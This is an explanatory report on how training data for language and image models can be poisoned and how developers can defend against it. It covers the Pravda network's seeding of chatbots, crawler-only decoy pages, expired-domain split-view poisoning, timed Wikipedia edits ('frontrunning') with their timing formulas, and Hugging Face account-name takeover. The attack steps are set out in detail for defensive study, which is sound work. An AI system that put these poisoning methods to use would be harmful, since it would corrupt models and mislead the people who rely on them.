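The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material from Russian state media, officials and influencers, and write nothing of their own. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* summarises a March 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024.

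Few people seem to read the results. The Decoder cites traffic data that give one of the sites fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, had already warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people. The group called this practice "LLM grooming", and its researchers described it as the network's "potential intent" in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

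Estimates of output vary. According to Pulse Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. NewsGuard's total for 2024 averages nearly 9,900 a day. The German site alone has published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023, but only about 100 a day in June 2026, according to an analysis by the broadcaster NDR described in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

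NewsGuard put 15 false stories from the network to ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a very different result in October 2025, when they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited Kremlin-linked sites, according to UTS (2025), an Australian university. NDR found the network cited in the answers to two of 30 queries.

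Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had labelled a claim as disinformation. The title of their article, to which *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) is an appendix, attributes the Pravda references to "information gaps, not manipulation". These gaps are data voids, which *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes as topics on which a search finds few results from legitimate sources. If no reputable newspaper has written about an invented scandal, a chatbot that searches the web may find only the Pravda version.

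A link in an answer therefore shows that the chatbot found a page while answering, not that the page was in the training corpus or affected training. To test for an effect on training, researchers would have to switch off web search or, better, train two models that differ only in whether their corpus includes the network. Until someone runs such a test, data voids explain the cited links better, and influence on training remains a reasonable suspicion. Centrum.cz cites the 250-document result to support that suspicion, but making a model produce gibberish is quite different from getting it to treat a news story as true.

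More recent evidence also points towards search. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported claims from a different Russian organisation, which is under EU sanctions, and 52% refuted them. Demos highlighted false material placed on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from Russia's Social Design Agency. The plans include about 200,000 web pages for Germany and monthly edits meant to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms.

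Whichever explanation is right, adding 150 domains to a denylist takes almost no effort, and each entry would remove an average of 24,000 articles from 2024 alone. The developer also has to apply these entries to the chatbot's search tool, because a training filter cannot stop a finished model from fetching a live page. Copies of the articles on other sites would remain. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) traced links to the network in Wikipedia's references and in the notes that users add to posts on X. Lawfare describes how such stories pass from fringe outlets into the wider web and no longer depend on the sites that first published them.

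### Pages meant to poison crawlers

Some people try to spoil training data as a protest. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, aims to get AI companies' crawlers to collect poisoned text, according to Futurism. An unnamed source told The Register, a technology news site, that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies.

Ordinary site owners can do something similar with decoys. A crawler's page request normally includes its name, so a web server can send the real page to people and a different one to the crawler. The owner can also add links that people would not see but a crawler will follow. The decoy might hold random sentences, or program code with small errors that a quality filter would not detect.

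If the gardening forum started doing this, blocking its domain would lose 10 million useful posts, while leaving it alone would let the decoys in. A rule blocking the decoys' folder would work only until the owner moved them. A reviewer who opened the forum in a browser would see ordinary gardening posts and find no reason to list it. Domain lists work best when everything on a site comes from one hostile owner, but this forum also has useful posts and shows the decoys only to crawlers.

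A developer could request a sample of pages twice, once under the crawler's name and once as an ordinary browser, and review sites that send different text. A mismatch doesn't prove deception, because pages also change for innocent reasons. Some owners would object to a crawler posing as a browser. If the owner is willing to provide an export, the developer can avoid the disguise.

A crawler that obeys robots.txt, the file listing the parts of a site that crawlers should not visit, would also avoid decoys that the owner has placed in those parts. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a stricter rule, adopted for copyright reasons, which dropped URLs from sites that had no robots.txt or had barred Common Crawl's crawler as of July 2024. This probably excluded some site owners with a motive for sabotage, along with many who had none.

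A backdoor takes far fewer pages than general damage does, so an attacker could hide them among other people's decoys.

### New domains and stale entries

Developers can catch new hostile sites that a browser would miss. A browser has to check a site at the moment of a visit, while developers can check pages crawled in May against the list as it stands in November. They lose this advantage if they use an old copy. The phishing category had 42,445 entries in the 2023 version that Penedo and colleagues used and 135,598 in October 2024, so a team that reused the 2023 version would have missed at least two-thirds of the October 2024 entries.

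Old copies of a blocklist are easy to use by accident. Users of a program that searches the UT1 blocklist must download updates by hand, according to its documentation (Docs.rs, *ut1_blocklist 0.3.2*). The Lucie team relied on UT1 labels already attached to RedPajama, an older web corpus, and such labels are only as recent as the corpus they come with.

Entries can also stay on a list after the threat has ended. abuse.ch's *URLhaus Database* lists a domain first seen in January 2021. All 11 of its malware addresses are offline, and one blocking service still refuses the domain while several others allow it. For training data, either decision could be right, because the entry is useful for a page saved in 2021 but may be wrong for one saved after a change of owner. If entries include a start date, an end date and a date of last review, the program can compare those dates with the crawl date.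 UT1 has a category for reassigned websites, but it held only eight entries in October 2024.

Maintainers can find rules that no longer match anything by running the list against live sites. *Who Filters the Filters* (2018) tested EasyList, a volunteer-maintained list for blocking adverts, on 10,000 websites every day for 74 days. The sample was the 5,000 most popular sites in a ranking and 5,000 chosen at random from the next 995,000. A corpus builder could run the same test on a sample from each new crawl, but should archive the rules that no longer match, because they may still match older crawls.

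### Copies on other domains

The text of a blocked page can reappear at an unlisted address. Qurium's *Hundreds of sites cloned to promote a Chinese gambling network* began with one copy of a Philippine news site, translated into Chinese. The investigators found hundreds more clones by looking at other sites on the same hosting network. Shared hosting is a useful clue, though innocent customers may use the same network.

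A developer can also search for the text. RefinedWeb used MinHash, a method that finds similar documents by comparing short fingerprints of their word sequences. If *s* is the share of five-token sequences that two documents have in common, the chance that its settings will match them is

1 − (1 − *s*^20)^450.

This gives a 99.4% chance of detecting a pair of pages with a similarity of 0.8 and a 76% chance at 0.75, but only about 0.04% at 0.5. It finds lightly edited copies but misses thorough rewrites and translations. RefinedWeb removed blocked addresses first and duplicates last, so it had no blocked text left to compare with the remaining pages. A developer who wants to catch copies of blocked pages has to keep those pages' fingerprints and drop every match, instead of leaving one copy as ordinary duplicate removal does.

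### Appeals and tampering

Site owners may learn that they are on a blocklist from visitors who can't open their site, but they are unlikely to find out that a training filter has dropped it, because no visitor will complain. According to UT1's 2020 readme, the list may contain mistakes, which people can report by emailing Prigent. Merged lists are harder to correct. BlackWeb combines more than 100 public lists and tells owners to find out which of them contains their domain. Even after the original maintainer fixes an error, old copies of the list will still contain it.

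Some maintainers add an allowlist that overrides known mistakes in the denylist, as in a merged list of 8.5 million domains described by Ecosyste.ms. Publishing the entries helps outsiders find other mistakes. McLarty links to the 399 domains for public review, and the *Octen-WebGR* team publishes each set of removals as a versioned list of changes. A public denylist also lets attackers check whether a site is on it, but they can often learn that from which sites appear in an open corpus.

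Someone can tamper with a denylist, since it is itself data from outside. Mail operators used a service called SpamCannibal to identify spam servers. To check the address 1.2.3.4, their software looked up "4.3.2.1.bl.spamcannibal.org", and any reply meant the address was on the list. The service had been inactive for months when somebody took over its domain in May 2018 and set it to reply to every lookup, so it reported every address as a source of spam, according to The Register's *SpamCannibal blacklist service reanimated by squatters, claims every IP address is spammy* (2018). An expert quoted in the article thought the culprit was probably a company that fills unused domains with adverts and had no particular interest in the blocklist.

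A developer would soon notice if a filter rejected the whole web, but could easily miss one hostile domain deleted from the list or a rival's website added to it. Before each run, the developer can compare the new version with the last one, have a person approve any change that affects many pages, and test a few addresses whose correct result is known. A run should also stop if a filter that normally removes about 1% of pages suddenly removes 20%, or none.

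## How can an approved source deliver altered data, and what stops it?

When SpamCannibal's domain changed hands, mail operators who still relied on it began receiving answers from the new owner. Similarly, an address on a developer's list of approved training data sources can stay the same after someone else takes control of what it delivers. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could already alter the training data, and had studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how easily an outsider could gain that ability. It described two ways of getting altered data into a dataset and assessed both against real datasets without poisoning any of them.

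### Buying a domain that a dataset points to

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses instead of images. LAION-400M, for example, lists 408 million addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Publishing only the addresses avoids storage costs and problems with privacy and copyright. Developers who train on the dataset must download the images from the original sites, possibly years after its makers did. If an attacker changes an image in the meantime, the developer receives a different image from the one the makers saw at that address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The attacker can replace the image but not the caption, which is part of the published list.

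The easiest way to gain control of an address is to wait until its owner stops paying for the domain and buy it. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. It counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that it did not exist, and as buyable only if a registrar also had it for sale. It left out domains already held by squatters, which can be slow and expensive to buy. It then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar to work out how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000.

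| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Purchasable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
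| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. Researchers tested COYO-700M on the day it was released and found that an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its data for under $1,000. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, and some domains had lapsed in that time.

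At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have been enough to buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

### Who would have received the poison, and what it would have done

The attack affects only people who download a dataset after the domain changes hands. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three with the most images and three at random, and logged the incoming requests, returning only error messages. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from ordinary web crawlers, so the team counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, visited all six domains, and made at least half its requests for those images. For CC3M, this cut 2,401 visitors to 64. Most of the visitors counted for one dataset also requested images in the random order of its published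 list, so they were almost certainly downloading it. Over six months, the team counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers tested the effect of poisoning on their own machines by training OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, on LAION-400M after replacing some of its images. To attack the label "apple", they found 1,000 captions containing the word, on domains within the $1,000 budget, and replaced their images with one unrelated picture. They did the same for nine other labels. The trained model gave the chosen picture the false label in 60% of cases. In a second set of attacks, they paired harmless pictures with captions marked as unsafe, and a filter used with the image generator Stable Diffusion wrongly classified 90% of those pictures as indecent. Each attack changed 1,000 images, or about 0.00025% of the dataset.

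The 60% and 90% are rough figures because they come from one trained model and ten pictures per test. The poison was also crude, since a duplicate filter could detect 1,000 copies of one picture. An attacker could vary the copies, but the team did not test whether that works as well.

### An edit timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

The second attack requires control of a page for only a short time. Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl its live pages in bulk, and instead offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, called dumps. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the next dump. But an attacker who knows when the dump program will reach an article can edit it just before then. Even if volunteers soon undo the edit, the dump permanently keeps the altered text. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

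The timing was easy to predict in 2022. Several programs ran side by side, each copying a block of articles in order of their ID numbers, and the English edition took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the start time, and the pace hardly varied from one dump to the next. If *t*₀ is the start of the current dump and *p*₀ the start of the previous one, an article copied at time *p* last time should come up at about

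*t* ≈ *t*₀ + (*p* − *p*₀).

An article copied nine hours into the previous dump would therefore be copied at about 5 p.m. if the current one started at 8 a.m. Wikimedia did not publish *p*, but the edit history narrows it down, because the article must have been copied after the newest edit in the dump and before the oldest edit missing from it. Articles earlier and later in the same block narrow it further. The estimates of *p* were within 27 minutes of the true time on average, and most of the forecasts for the next dump were within about 30 minutes of the team's best estimate.

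To find out how long bad edits last, the team collected all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched the editors' comments for words such as "revert". They assumed each reversal undid the previous edit. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit.

A malicious edit can fail in two ways. It can arrive after the program has copied the article, or volunteers can undo it before the program gets there. For an edit made at a chosen distance from the forecast time, the success rate is the average over all articles of

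(1 if the edit arrives before copying, otherwise 0) × (chance that nobody undoes it before copying).

The team tried many distances, and the best one gave 6.5%. They knew each copying time only as a range, so they counted an edit as late if it came after the earliest possible time, and required other edits to last until the latest possible time. These choices make 6.5% a deliberately low figure and help explain why it is so far below 32%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 altered articles in the dump would have to make about 3,800 edits, and Wikipedia would probably intervene by limiting their editing or banning them. An attacker interested in only a few particular articles is more likely to succeed and can try again at the next dump.

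Of 35 other Wikipedia language editions, 22 were easier to poison than English, with estimates from 0.95% to 25.3% and a median of 8.2%. The smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is more regular. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia for these languages because there is less other text.

### Checking hashes at download

To stop split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues want dataset makers to publish a SHA-256 hash of every image next to its address. The download program hashes each file it receives and discards any that doesn't match, including altered images served by someone who has bought an expired domain.

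The makers have to compute the hash when they first collect the image. If they wait until release, some of the domains could already belong to somebody else, as the COYO-700M result shows, and the hash would match the replacement image. The list of hashes also needs protection, because an attacker who can edit it can make any file pass. A digital signature on the list lets users detect such edits.

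Websites often change their images for ordinary reasons, such as saving them in a smaller size, and a strict hash check rejects those images too. The team had kept the original CC3M images from 2018. When they downloaded the dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have thrown away 62% of the images still online.

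Nobody had kept the original files for LAION-400M, so the team could not compare hashes. Instead, they used similarity scores from CLIP, the kind of model they had trained in the poisoning test, and found that about 175 million of the 408 million images had changed noticeably within five months of release. A check against hashes from the release date would have rejected all of those, and probably many more that had changed too little to affect the score. The team examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. Judging by this sample, a strict hash check would discard a lot of harmless data to stop an attack that nobody has yet observed.

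Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, tolerate small changes, so they would keep more of the data. However, an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so although these hashes are good for detecting accidental changes, they are poor protection against a determined attacker.

The team's search for past attacks suggests a compromise. They looked for domains whose images had changed and whose registration was newer than the dataset. Among CC3M domains with more than ten images, only three met both conditions. One belonged to a squatter who served adverts, and the other two had the same owners as before, who had let the registration lapse temporarily. A developer who rejected changed images only from domains that had also changed owners would keep most of the 1.8 million images that a strict check loses. This rule would miss hacked sites and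 owners who had turned hostile, and registration records can be incomplete.

### Which datasets and download tools use hashes

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the ten now come with SHA-256 hashes. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. In October 2026, PyPI's *img2dataset* page still listed the check as off by default, with a warning that it can reject good images that websites have slightly changed. By default, the program does save a SHA-256 hash of each file it downloads, but it doesn't compare that hash with the expected one.

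| Dataset | Published hashes | Check at download |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three LAION sets from 2022 | SHA-256 of each image | img2dataset, if the user turns it on |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes only | No cryptographic check |
| FaceScrub | Cryptographic | One of six popular scripts, by default |
| PubFig | Cryptographic, since version 1.2 | One of six popular scripts, as a separate step |
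| VGG Face, MMC4, RefinedWeb, OBELISC | None | None |
| Wikimedia's new exports | SHA-256 of each file | A standard command that the user runs |

The entries for image datasets come from the 2024 revision of the Carlini paper, so some maintainers may have added hashes since. The makers of MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC published their image links without hashes, even though the first version of the paper had already appeared. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues report, many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

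The security company Trail of Bits argued in *Datasig* (2025) that most organisations could not work out after an attack which data had trained a model, and that the field lacked tools for fingerprinting training data without storing all of it. The company was presenting its own tool for this, so it had an interest in saying that such tools were missing.

Wikimedia has replaced the older MD5 and SHA-1 hashes with stronger SHA-256 hashes for its new exports, according to *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. Each export has one file that lists the hashes of all the other files. This file appears only after the export has finished successfully.

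A program that verifies downloads should reject any file that has no listed hash. In September 2025, a user reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that the SHA-1 list for the English dump was 23 kilobytes long, down from 135 in August, and that the MD5 list had shrunk from 124 kilobytes to 476 bytes. The cause may well have been an unfinished job, but a program that checks only files with a listed hash would have accepted most of that dump unchecked.

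None of these hashes protects against frontrunning. The malicious edit is already in the dump when Wikimedia computes the hash, so the altered file matches the hash.

### Random order and delayed release

Frontrunning depends on timing, and Carlini and colleagues suggested two ways of upsetting it. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when an article was due and would have to keep the bad text in place for the whole run. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. In a run of 24 hours, the chance that the program copies a given article during a particular 2.5-hour period is

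2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 10%,

which would protect about 90% of articles. Oddly, the remaining 10% is larger than the 6.5% estimated for the attack with no defence at all. The two figures rest on different assumptions, one deliberately pessimistic about the attacker's success and the other treating every bad edit as if it lasted exactly the average time, so subtracting one from the other says nothing about the gain. An attacker who used several accounts to keep putting the edit back would also do better than 10%.

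Delayed release is more thorough. The program copies an article, waits, and then applies any corrections that trusted editors have made in the meantime. A five-minute wait catches about half of the bad edits that volunteers eventually undo, and a one-day wait catches about 90%. The corrections have to come from trusted editors, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text.

Both defences work less well on articles that get little attention and in languages with few volunteers, where bad edits last longer. Neither catches a false statement so plausible that nobody undoes it.

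Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness. In January 2026 it stopped producing the mid-month dump and began publishing a new set of exports alongside the old ones (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The announced changes affect the schedule and the files, but don't include random order or a waiting period. An attacker now has one chance a month instead of two, though an edit that gets in stays in the latest dump for longer. The 6.5% estimate is for the process used in 2022 and may not hold for the new exports.

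Without waiting for Wikimedia to act, developers can set a dump aside for a week, look up which articles have had edits undone since, and take the corrected text. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, sells a live stream of changes that would make this easier. It also sells snapshots refreshed on a schedule that the customer controls, and a developer who keeps that schedule private makes it harder for an attacker to time an edit. The service also supplies a "revert risk" score, which estimates how likely editors are to undo a change, and extended it to the Wikidata database in April 2026. A developer could hold back high-scoring changes for longer.

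### Why a fresh crawl has nothing to compare with

Hashes and delays work only if somebody has a good copy or will notice a bad one. A page that a crawler saves for the first time has no earlier version to compare it with and usually no editors checking it. Carlini and colleagues raised this objection before the NSA and its partners did.

An older crawl is only a partial substitute. In LAION-400M, 43% of images changed within five months, so a developer who treated every change as suspect would have to discard much of the web. The older copy could also already be poisoned. Common Crawl's archive stores the pages themselves, so everyone who downloads a given crawl gets the same files, and someone who buys an expired domain after the crawl cannot alter them. However, the archive also preserves any page that was already malicious when it was crawled.

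A comparison might reveal little when the change is a comment, because an attacker's comment, like an honest reader's, adds a few dozen words to an otherwise unchanged page. When Graf and colleagues ran pages through the Dolma 3 filters, 7.2% of those with their original comments survived, compared with 5.5% of those with hostile comments, a difference they do not consider significant. They also had a model rewrite the pages, as some developers do to produce cleaner training text. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived with their meaning intact.

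### Accepting only what several sites agree on

For web crawls, Carlini and colleagues, like the NSA and its partners, suggest accepting an item only if many different websites carry it. If the rule required five sites, an attacker would have to control five to get a false caption for a picture accepted. This would be especially difficult for someone who buys expired domains, because they cannot change the captions and would need five domains they could buy whose captions already matched.

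The Pravda network has about 150 sites, so it could satisfy a rule requiring an article to appear on five sites by copying one article across its own. News agencies can cause the same problem without meaning to deceive, since hundreds of newspapers may print one report and repeat any mistake in it. Counting owners instead of domains would help, but owners can use different registrations to hide that they control several sites. The developer also has to count copies before removing duplicates, because removing them first would destroy the evidence of how many sites published the article.

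Requiring copies to match exactly would fail whenever a site resized a picture, but tolerating small differences also lets an attacker make some of the changes that perceptual hashes allow. Carlini and colleagues left the details to later work because these depend on how each developer processes the data.

Hardly any of the gardening forum's posts would pass a check that required the whole page to appear on several unrelated sites, so agreement between sites is more useful for checking individual facts. A developer could check that several sites give the same date for a battle, for example, but the program would then have to extract the date from differently worded text.

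### Pages that only crawlers see

Sending decoys to crawlers, as some site owners do, is a form of cloaking, which means showing different pages to different visitors. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes its older use in scams. A criminal site detects search engines and security scanners and shows them a harmless page, but shows people the harmful one. To poison training data, an attacker shows the harmful page to the crawler and the harmless one to people.

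Besides the name that a visitor gives, such sites can check the installed fonts, screen size, plugins and language settings, which together form a fingerprint of the browser. A crawler that merely calls itself Firefox may lack a convincing fingerprint. A developer comparing the two versions of a page should therefore fetch one with a real browser, preferably from a network that the site does not associate with the crawler.

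Some cloaking is a commercial product. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) quotes a report on a service from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. The service sends unwanted AI crawlers to machine-written pages about real science unrelated to the site. If the gardening forum's owner switched it on, the developer would collect accurate paragraphs about physics instead of the forum's posts. Other tools are meant to do damage. A website owner can pass crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, which returns text and program code with deliberate errors. The errors then arrive under the address of an approved site.

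In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such pages reach training data. They searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for eight addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving generated pages. They found 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages, and 14 from Poison Fountain. One Nepenthes page from early 2025 had reached FineWeb.

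All three addresses belonged to people who had built the tools. The one independent site that used Poison Fountain did not appear in Common Crawl. The study therefore shows that a crawler will store such pages, but gives no example of an ordinary, respectable site delivering them. AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect, so they may have more or fewer of these pages than Common Crawl.

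Filters would let much of this material through. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found defects in 66.5% of it, such as a program that did the opposite of what it should in each of two cases. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. StarCoder2's training data comes from uploaded code, not web pages, so somebody would have to post the faulty programs to GitHub first. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text passed, depending on which corpus's filters the team copied. Most of the rejections came from a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which removed genuine technical manuals even more often.

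Language models could not reliably do the checking either. The team gave six of them the same instructions as the human checkers, and their agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The human checkers' agreement with each other was 0.92. A denylist of hashes would also be useless, because Poison Fountain writes a new page for every request. And if the developer's first visit to a site collects a decoy, a hash of that page will only confirm that later copies match the decoy.

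### Taking over a dataset's name

Developers often fetch data from a hosting platform by name, and names can change hands as domains do. On Hugging Face, a name has two parts, the account and the item, as in "GardenLab/tomato-questions". Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then upload something else under the old item name, and every program that fetches the item by that name will get the replacement.

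Users usually get some warning when an account is deleted, because downloads fail until somebody registers the name again. Transfers are more dangerous because downloads never fail. Suppose GardenLab merges with another group, moves its files to the new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so nobody updates their programs. If an attacker then registers "GardenLab" and uploads a file under the old name, the redirect stops and those programs download the attacker's version.

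Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with models. They registered abandoned account names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still listed, uploaded models with hidden code, and gained access to the machines that ran the models. They also found thousands of public software projects that referred to names anyone could claim. After their report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared. They did not test datasets, but Hugging Face names those the same way, so a similar attack would probably work.

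The usual remedy is to request an exact version as well as a name. Each saved version on Hugging Face has an identifier computed from its contents, and a developer can include that identifier in the download command. An attacker who recreates the account cannot give different contents the old identifier, so the download fails instead of delivering the replacement. This also protects against someone who steals the password of an account still in use, provided the developer recorded the identifier before the theft. Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a checked copy of important data on the developer's own storage and searching code for old names, including in comments and default settings, where people tend to overlook them.

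Specifying an exact version does not help a developer who picks the wrong account. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* summarises a case in which a researcher registered a company's name as an organisation on the platform, and employees of the company joined it, believing it was official. An outside developer looking for the company's datasets would probably have been no better at recognising that the account was unofficial. A reviewer should therefore get the account name from the company's website, not from the platform's search page.

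## How can a developer prove who published a file, and when?

A developer who has downloaded the right file from the right account may later have to prove it to someone else, such as a customer or a regulator. That person may ask whether the file is unchanged, who published it, whether it existed by a certain date, or whether its contents are true and harmless. Each question needs different evidence. Cryptographic tools can help answer the first three, but they can't show that a file's contents are true or harmless.

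| Tool | Is the file unchanged? | Who published it? | When did it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Yes, if the hash comes from a safe place | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes, since signing | Yes, if the key's owner is known | Only on the signer's word |
| Trusted timestamp | Yes, since the stamped time | No | By the stamped time |
| TLS proof | Yes, since the download | Names the website that sent it | At the download, if the witness is honest |
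| Signed web archive | Yes, since archiving | Names the archiver, not the website's owner | With a trusted timestamp |
| Content Credentials | Yes, since the last signed edit | Names the signer | With a trusted timestamp |

### A signed copy of data.gov

Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab (2025) has copied Data.gov, the US government's catalogue of public datasets, because government documents often change or disappear. The catalogue listed 301,000 datasets in November 2024, 307,000 in mid-January 2025 and 305,000 at the end of that month, and many of the links did not work. The lab notes that ordinary reorganisation of websites can cause this. Its copy now holds 311,604 datasets and 17.9 terabytes, according to its *Data.gov Archive Search*.

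One of those datasets contains fruit and vegetable prices from the Department of Agriculture. The Library Innovation Lab stores each dataset as a package containing the downloaded files, the web server's response headers and the catalogue's description. The package also has a list of the files' SHA-256 hashes, a second list with hashes of the package's own records (including the first list), and a folder of signatures. A signature on the second list therefore covers everything in the package.

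If somebody changes one price, the file no longer matches the first list. If they update the first list to match the changed file, that list no longer matches the second. If they update both lists, the signature check fails.

Molly Hardy, a project lead at the lab, compares the signature to a wax seal. The signature lets users check that a copy hasn't changed since the lab made it. But the Department of Agriculture did not sign the prices. If someone had altered them on the government's website before the lab's first visit, Harvard would have unknowingly signed the altered version. The lab also collects only the files that the catalogue links to directly. If an entry links to a web page instead, the signed package lacks the data behind that page.

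If the department signed its own files, a developer could check a copy from any source without relying on Harvard. Signing would take little work, because a signature covers a short hash however large the dataset is. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing the entire Harvard archive would take about ten hours.

### Connecting a key to a name

To rely on a signature, the developer has to find out who holds the secret key. The publisher can print the matching public key in a research paper, for example, or a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for keys) can issue a certificate linking the key to a name. The NSA and its partners encourage organisations to use trusted authorities when they sign datasets.

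Before issuing a website certificate, a certificate authority usually checks only that the applicant controls the domain. Someone who buys an expired domain can therefore get a genuine certificate for it and sign files under the old owner's name. A developer who relies on domain certificates should check when the domain last changed owners.

A hosting platform can also confirm which account uploaded a file. PyPI does this on its page for *bagit* (2025), a program that handles packages like Harvard's. PyPI confirmed that the file with a given hash came from the listed publisher, whose automated process on GitHub had signed it, and the page links to an entry in a public log. A thief who takes over the publisher's account could get the same confirmation for a malicious file, though the real owner might notice it in the log. A dataset platform could use the same method.

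### When someone steals a key

Suppose a thief copies GardenLab's secret key on 3 June, and the lab discovers the theft a week later. During that week, the thief can sign a poisoned dataset that passes every check. GardenLab then asks the certificate authority to revoke its certificate so that users stop trusting it. This works only if users' software checks for revocations, and it also casts doubt on the datasets that GardenLab signed honestly in earlier years.

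The thief can still sign a new file and date it 1 May. NIST (2009), the US standards institute, explains that a date inside a signed message gives no assurance of when it was signed unless there is a reason to trust the clock. Without independent evidence of the date, users cannot tell the lab's old signatures from the thief's backdated ones, so they have to doubt them all. Datasets with an independent timestamp from before 3 June remain trustworthy. If nobody knows when the theft happened, GardenLab has to compare its published datasets with its own safe copies and sign them again with a new key.

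Webrecorder's *WACZ Signing and Verification*, a specification for signed web archives, allows a second certificate as a fallback if the main one is compromised. The fallback helps if the problem is with the main certificate or the authority that issued it, but not if someone has stolen the secret key, because both certificates are for the same signature.

Where the key is stored affects how easily someone can steal it. The simplest setup in *wacz-signing*, a tool from the Harvard lab available on PyPI, uses the key files that a web server already keeps for its Let's Encrypt certificate. This is convenient and free, but an intruder who takes over the server can also sign archives. A publisher of important datasets should keep the signing key on a separate device that never releases it.

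### Timestamps from an independent clock

To get a trusted timestamp, GardenLab sends the hash of its dataset to a timestamp authority, which never needs to see the data. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result. Anyone with the dataset can later hash it again and check the authority's signature.

A signer can also have the signature timestamped. An internet standard published by the RFC Editor describes this as a way to keep a signature useful after its certificate expires, because the timestamp shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. This matters for training data because a dataset can stay in use for years, and website certificates expire within months.

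OpenTimestamps, a free alternative, records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, so users don't have to trust one authority's clock. PageCrawl, a company that sells web archiving, says the proofs typically take a few hours to become final. That delay hardly matters for a dataset that changes once a year.

A timestamp gives only the latest date on which a file could have been created. An attacker can write a poisoned page and get a genuine timestamp for it the same day. Timestamps are more useful for ruling out later changes. If a domain changed hands in 2024, for example, a copy with a trusted timestamp from 2023 cannot contain anything the new owner wrote.

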